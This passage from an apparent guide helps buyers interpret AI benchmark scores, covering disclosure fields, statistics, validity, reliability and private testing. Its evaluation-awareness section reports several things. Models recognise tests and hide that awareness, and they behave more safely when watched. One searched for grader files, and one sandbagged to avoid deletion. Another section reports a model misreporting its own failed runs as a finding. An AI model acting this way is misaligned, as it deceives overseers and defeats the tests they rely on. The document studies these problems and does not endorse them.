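That guide is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan. It wrote the guide for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks. It asks them to inspect test questions by hand, look for signs that top models are close to a benchmark's maximum score, and check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample. It also asks them to record any change they make to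 prompts or scoring rules between runs, along with the reason for it and its effect on the results. A developer that did the same would leave a record of how much tuning went into its score.

The guide also separates how a model generates its answers from how the tester scores them, which helps with the dispute over shared scaffolds. Scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to measure the most each model can do.

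However, agent tests are largely out of scope. The network says many of its practices still apply to them, but it leaves the design of scaffolds and test environments to other documents, including the NIST draft. It also does not cover how to interpret results. Readers of a 2026 card most need help with these subjects, because so many headline scores now come from agents.

Under SB 53, voluntary practices can become binding if a large developer adopts them in its safety framework. The law requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, and it penalises them for breaking those frameworks. If a developer's framework promised to follow AI 800-2 in tests for catastrophic risk, omitting the confidence intervals could violate the law. Making the same promise about coding scores in a blog post would not create this obligation.

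Outside auditors may also start work before the Illinois rules require them. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under that month's voluntary White House accord. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be in place before they have those standards to audit against. An audit of internal controls might not examine benchmark scores.

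### What public buyers can demand

A large customer can ask for information that the law doesn't require. In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, which tells federal agencies buying large language models to obtain at least an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to give feedback, and a model, system or data card.

The memo carries out an executive order on political neutrality in AI, so it mainly addresses whether a model's answers are truthful and free of ideological bias. It describes a card as a summary of how the vendor trained the model, the risks and mitigations it identified, and the model's benchmark scores. It doesn't set a detailed format for those scores, so a vendor could apparently comply with a table of model names and percentages that gives neither the benchmark version nor the scaffold.

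An agency that wants more disclosure can require it in the contract. A clause could require the vendor to state the model snapshot, benchmark version, scaffold, run settings and number of runs for every score in its bid, and to report any later correction. Private companies can use the same clause, which would also let them sue if the vendor breaks it. The state AI laws don't give them that remedy, because only an attorney general can enforce those laws.

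## What a card can and cannot tell a buyer

Suppose a software company is choosing between two AI coding agents. Vendor A reports 82% on a 500-task coding benchmark, and vendor B reports 79%. Buyers often face this decision, and the answer depends mostly on what each vendor discloses alongside its score.

### Two entries for the same benchmark

Vendor B's entry is one row of a table. It gives the product's name, the benchmark's name and the score, with a footnote that reads "internal scaffold, maximum effort". Vendor A fills in every field:

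| Field | Vendor A's entry | What the buyer may conclude about A | What stays open for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Snapshot of 6 October 2026, standard safeguards on, same as the one on sale | The score belongs to the model the buyer would get | B may have tested an older or unreleased snapshot |
| Benchmark | Version 2.1, public split, all 500 tasks, run 12–16 October 2026 | Anyone can rerun the same tasks | B may have used another version or left tasks out |
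| Metric and grader | Share of tasks solved in one attempt; the benchmark's own tests, unmodified | One attempt solves about four tasks in five | 79% may be the best of several attempts |
| Scaffold | A's own agent, version 3.2, on sale, no web access; 76% in the public mini-swe-agent | 82% is the figure for A's product, and 76% is the one to compare with other models | Customers may have no access to B's scaffold |
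| Settings | High effort, at most 1 million tokens and 60 minutes per task | The buyer can copy the settings and estimate the cost | Maximum effort may cost more than the buyer would pay |
| Runs | Five per task: 350 tasks passed every time, 110 sometimes, 40 never | The agent solved 70% of the tasks every time | A second run might give a different score |
| Margin | 95% interval of ±2.8 points; no runs excluded | The success rate on similar tasks is probably between 79% and 85% | The margin is about ±3.6 points if B ran all 500 tasks once |
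| Selection | Three snapshots tested; the score comes from a fresh run of the chosen one | Lucky selection did not raise the score | B may have published the best of many results |
| Contamination | Tasks public since November 2025, training cutoff March 2026; a search flagged 30 tasks; 81.1% without them | Exact copies of tasks added little, though the search may have missed paraphrases | B may not have checked |
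| Outside check | A laboratory reran 100 random tasks once for a fixed fee, and A had no veto; 80% | A has not grossly exaggerated, but the check has a margin of about 8 points | Nobody outside B has confirmed the score |
| Corrections | None by 1 December 2026 | A knows of no error in the entry | B may have found an error and not said so |

Vendor A's entry contains three figures below 82%. Vendor B's card might well contain similar figures if B had run the same checks and published the results, so their absence should not count in B's favor.

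The 3-point gap could easily be chance. Treating each score as one run of 500 tasks, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.72 points for A and 1.82 for B. If the two runs are independent, then:

standard error of the gap = sqrt(1.72² + 1.82²) ≈ 2.5 points

The gap is therefore 3 / 2.5, or about 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good agents would differ by at least that much in about 23% of such comparisons. Vendor A's extra runs cut its own standard error to 1.4 points, but this only raises the ratio to 1.3.

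Because both agents took the same test, results for each task could help a buyer judge whether chance explains the gap. On a single run, A would pass 410 tasks and B 395, but the headline percentages don't show how many tasks they disagree on. If they disagree on only 25 tasks, with 20 passed only by A and 5 only by B, the standard error of the gap falls to 1 point, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If they disagree on 105 tasks, with 60 passed only by A and 45 only by B, the standard error is 2 points, and chance remains a plausible explanation.

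Suppose the buyer asks B for a score in mini-swe-agent, and B reports 78%. B leads by 2 points in the shared scaffold, but A leads by 3 when each uses its own. Neither lead is convincing, so the buyer can conclude that the two are close on this benchmark. The buyer should then choose on other grounds, such as price or performance on the company's own code.

### Whether the benchmark measures the ability it names

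Vendor A's entry describes the test precisely, but the test may not measure what the buyer needs. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers name. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers at leading AI conferences. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined the ability they meant to test, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

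Reusing existing material can also narrow what a test covers. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it handles harder arithmetic.

These percentages don't apply directly to the benchmarks in a 2026 card. The review stops in 2024 and covers conference papers, while many current agent benchmarks come from companies and use real code. Its reviewers also agreed only moderately with one another. But even a benchmark made of real bug reports leaves out parts of a programmer's job, such as deciding what to build. A vendor that cites 82% as evidence that its agent "does software engineering" is claiming more than the test measured.

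One way to check whether a benchmark measures the intended ability is to see whether similar tests agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two conditions that measurement theorists use. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). A buyer can roughly apply this by comparing two models on several coding benchmarks. If one model leads on one benchmark and trails on three, its lead probably reflects some peculiarity of that one test.

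The grader can also undermine validity. The scoring program for ComtradeBench, the trade-data test in which the scaffold handled most of the task, never compared the submitted records with the true ones. Zhang and colleagues found that a made-up set of records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set, and an empty file with well-formed documentation scored 0.648. A card could have correctly named the grader and its version without revealing this flaw. Buyers can look for outside reviews of a benchmark, but these often find problems or reach no verdict. In October 2026, Epoch AI graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge four more.

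### Different work, tools and safeguards

Even a valid test differs from a buyer's work. Hughes and Alexander (2026) point out in *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* that most data science benchmarks test separate parts of the job. They built a benchmark from 40 complete projects and found that models varied considerably in how well they completed them. An agent that does well on each step when tested separately may still carry an early mistake through to the final report.

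Some benchmarks come closer to office work. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* covers tasks in sales, finance, human resources and three other business functions, using 47 real tools. Zapier sells automation software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it names what it tested. One row is labelled "Claude Fable 5.1 (with Opus 5 Fallback)", which shows that a second model finished some of the work.

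A product can be safer than the setup used to test its model. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compares how often several models cause unwanted outcomes when they operate a computer. To make the comparison fair, it used a generic scaffold and left out protections that its products normally include, such as automatic review of actions. OpenAI says Astra does better with these protections. Readers can tell from this disclosure that the comparison covers models rather than products, and that a customer who builds on the bare model would have to add similar protections.

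### What an average hides

Vendor A's 82% could describe agents that behave very differently from one run to the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this with a score they call outcome consistency. For each task, p is the share of runs that succeed, and:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

A task that always passes or always fails contributes 1, and a task that passes half the time contributes 0. Three agents could all average 82% on the benchmark:

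| Agent | Outcome consistency | What it means for a user |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 410 tasks and always fails the other 90 | 1.00 | Staff can learn which jobs to keep away from it |
| Vendor A's agent, if its 110 uncertain tasks split evenly between p near 0 or 1 and p near one half | 0.82 | Staff can trust it on many jobs but need to check the rest |
| Has an 82% chance of solving any task | 0.41 | Any result may be wrong, so staff have to check everything |

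Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Outcome consistency was low for every model. Accuracy rose a great deal over the period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and most of that improvement was on τ-bench. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

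The researchers also rewrote each instruction five ways without changing its meaning, and many models did worse on the new versions. But most models performed well even when the researchers made tools time out or return errors. A buyer whose staff phrase requests in their own way should therefore worry more about wording than about unreliable tools.

An agent that could detect when it was likely to fail could ask for help. Rabanser and colleagues had each model rate its confidence after each task. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches their success rate more closely on average. But a model can be perfectly calibrated without its confidence showing which answers to check, for example if it reports 80% confidence every time and is right 80% of the time. On GAIA, models had not become noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures,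 and some of the newest had become worse.

The study covers two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, so a different product might be more consistent. Its 26 τ-bench tasks are also too few to detect small differences between models. Still, it gives buyers a good reason to ask for results from repeated runs. Averages can also hide very poor results. In other work, on the repaired ComtradeBench, GPT-4o had the fifth-best mean of eight models but scored zero in its worst case, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787.

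A buyer can accept more inconsistency if a person checks the output. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (March 2026), a response to the US standards agency's draft guidance, Princeton researchers argue that 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant whose work a person reviews, but inadequate for an agent that works alone. If a buyer gave A's agent 200 jobs a month and it did as well as on the benchmark, it would get 36 wrong. Programmers who reviewed every change would lose some time to those 36, but if the changes went straight to customers, the product would have 36 faults.

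### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may notice a company that looks artificial, a tool that returns implausible data, or a scenario that seems designed to tempt it. It can then behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that help people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

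The 96% figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently because it suspected a test. To interpret the figure, a reader would also need to know how often the model suspects a test during real work. A model that raises the possibility in 96% of tests and 90% of real sessions can barely tell the two apart. If it does so in only 5% of real sessions, its suspicion is a reliable signal that it could act on.

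OpenAI acknowledges that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, and runs other AI agents that look for misbehaviour. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes results from the UK institute, summarised in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who searched transcripts for stated suspicion would therefore have missed most cases in which the model recognised a test.

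Some evidence indicates that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers altered a model's awareness. Covert harmful behaviour increased when they removed the awareness and decreased when they added it. This suggests that an aware model can look safer in a test than it would be in use. Apollo Research (2026), where Hobbhahn works, expects more capable models to be better at hiding their awareness.

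A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens claims about its behaviour more than claims about its skill. Recognising a test doesn't give a model an ability it lacks. If A's agent works out that it is taking a coding benchmark, it still has to write code that passes the tests. But a capable model can follow a rule in a test and break it elsewhere. A card may state that the agent never deleted files without permission in 1,000 trials, but this is weaker evidence about real use if the agent recognised most of those trials as tests.

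Skill scores can be distorted too. A model that looks for the grading program may find a way to cheat, which makes its score too high. Hobbhahn reports that models have searched for files with names such as "grader.py". A model can also fail on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. IAPS describes one that worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Sandbagging is a serious concern in tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score reassures people. It is much less of a concern for a vendor's coding score, because an agent that held back would only make the vendor's product look worse.

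### How well rank predicts real work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a test of six leading models on 11 tasks from the work of Epoch AI's own staff, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The researchers judged the results against the standards they expect of employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

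An output that meets 65% of the requirements still fails, because someone has to find and fix the rest. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A colleague who read only the conclusion would have been misled. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

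Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A buyer therefore could not conclude from even the best available benchmark scores that a model could take over these jobs.

The result is weaker evidence on whether the ranking itself is wrong. In October, the two best models on Epoch's work tasks were also at or near the top of its index, so a buyer who chose by rank would have chosen well among those six. The tasks come from one research organisation, and a law firm or factory might get a different order. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks once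 models can do them, the remaining set will tend to show models falling short, however much they improve.

A model's overall rank is a poor guide to how well it does a particular kind of work. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found that the later GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but did badly at software engineering. A company buying a coding agent should look at coding results instead of the overall rank.

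### Running a private test

The buyer should first ask B for the missing fields. This takes little more than an email, and a vendor that can't name its snapshot or number of runs probably keeps poor records. If the choice still matters after that, the buyer can test both agents on its own work.

Epoch AI suggests a simple method: pick tasks that people do regularly, see how well the AI does them, and check again as models improve. For the software company, these could be 50 repairs that its programmers finished in the past year. It would restore the code to its state before each repair and give both agents the original request. The steps are:

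1. Write down what counts as acceptable before any run, such as a change that a senior programmer would merge without edits.
2. Use the scaffold, tools and permissions that staff will have, on a copy of the code that can't affect customers.
3. Run each task five times with each agent, and reword some of the requests.
4. Have programmers judge the changes without knowing which agent wrote them.
5. Record the kind and severity of each failure as well as the count.

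Private tasks are unlikely to be in a model's training data if the vendor agrees not to train on what the buyer sends. Real code and realistic tools also make it harder for the model to recognise a test.

A 50-task test is too small to show whether a 3-point gap between A and B is real. If both agents solve about 70% of the tasks, the standard error of the gap is about 9 points, or between 6 and 7 if they tend to fail on the same tasks. The buyer would need about 1,400 tasks for a 3-point gap to equal two standard errors. A small test can still reveal a large difference, or a fault that rules one agent out, such as a habit of editing unrelated files.

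Staff time is likely to be the main cost. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2 (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). A run that uses 1 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens would cost $10, so the 500 runs would cost $5,000. Artificial Analysis recorded a cost of $26.54 per task for the model at maximum effort, which would raise the total for the runs to about $13,300. Preparing 50 tasks at three hours each and spending another 50 hours on review takes 200 hours, or $20,000 at $100 an hour. The whole test would cost between $25,000 and $33,000. With 20 tasks and three runs each, the buyer might spend about $9,000, but could detect only very large differences.

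### Fixing the snapshot and testing again

The test results apply to the version the buyer tested, so the contract should name the model snapshot, scaffold version, safeguards and any fallback model. It should also require notice, perhaps 60 days, before the vendor changes or withdraws any of them, and let the buyer leave without penalty if the replacement does clearly worse on an agreed test.

Vendors have good reasons to resist a complete freeze. They may need to fix a security hole the same day, which an exception for urgent fixes, with prompt notice, would allow. Keeping old snapshots in service also costs money, and a fixed support period would limit that cost. A small customer may have no power to negotiate these terms, but it can still choose a dated snapshot where the vendor offers one and test again when that snapshot expires.

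Later tests can take much less work because the tasks already exist. The most informative tasks to rerun are those the agent passed every time. Suppose there are 35 of these, and the agent's true success rate on them is 95%. If each were rerun once, about two would fail by chance, and five or more would fail only about 3% of the time. Five failures after an update would therefore be a good reason to investigate before giving staff the new version.

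### When the card is enough

A buyer can make some decisions without a private test. The card alone is often enough to rule out an agent, for example if its developer reports 45% under favourable conditions and several rivals score about 80% on the same version of the benchmark. A wide gap between models under matched conditions may also be enough to choose between them, if the benchmark resembles the buyer's work. Even a card with little detail may be enough if the buyer can cancel at any time and a person checks everything the agent produces.

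The card is not enough if the agent will work unattended, handle customers' data or make changes that are hard to reverse. In those cases the buyer depends on the agent's consistency and behaviour, and benchmark averages are least informative about these. Even after a private test, it makes sense to start with limited permissions and log what the agent does.

Whether a test is worth running also depends on the size of the purchase. If the company has five programmers and each subscription costs $100 a month, it will spend $6,000 a year, and a $25,000 test would cost more than four years of subscriptions. It should pick either agent, try it for a month and switch if the work is poor. If it has 500 programmers, it will spend $600,000 a year, and the same test would cost about 4% of that.
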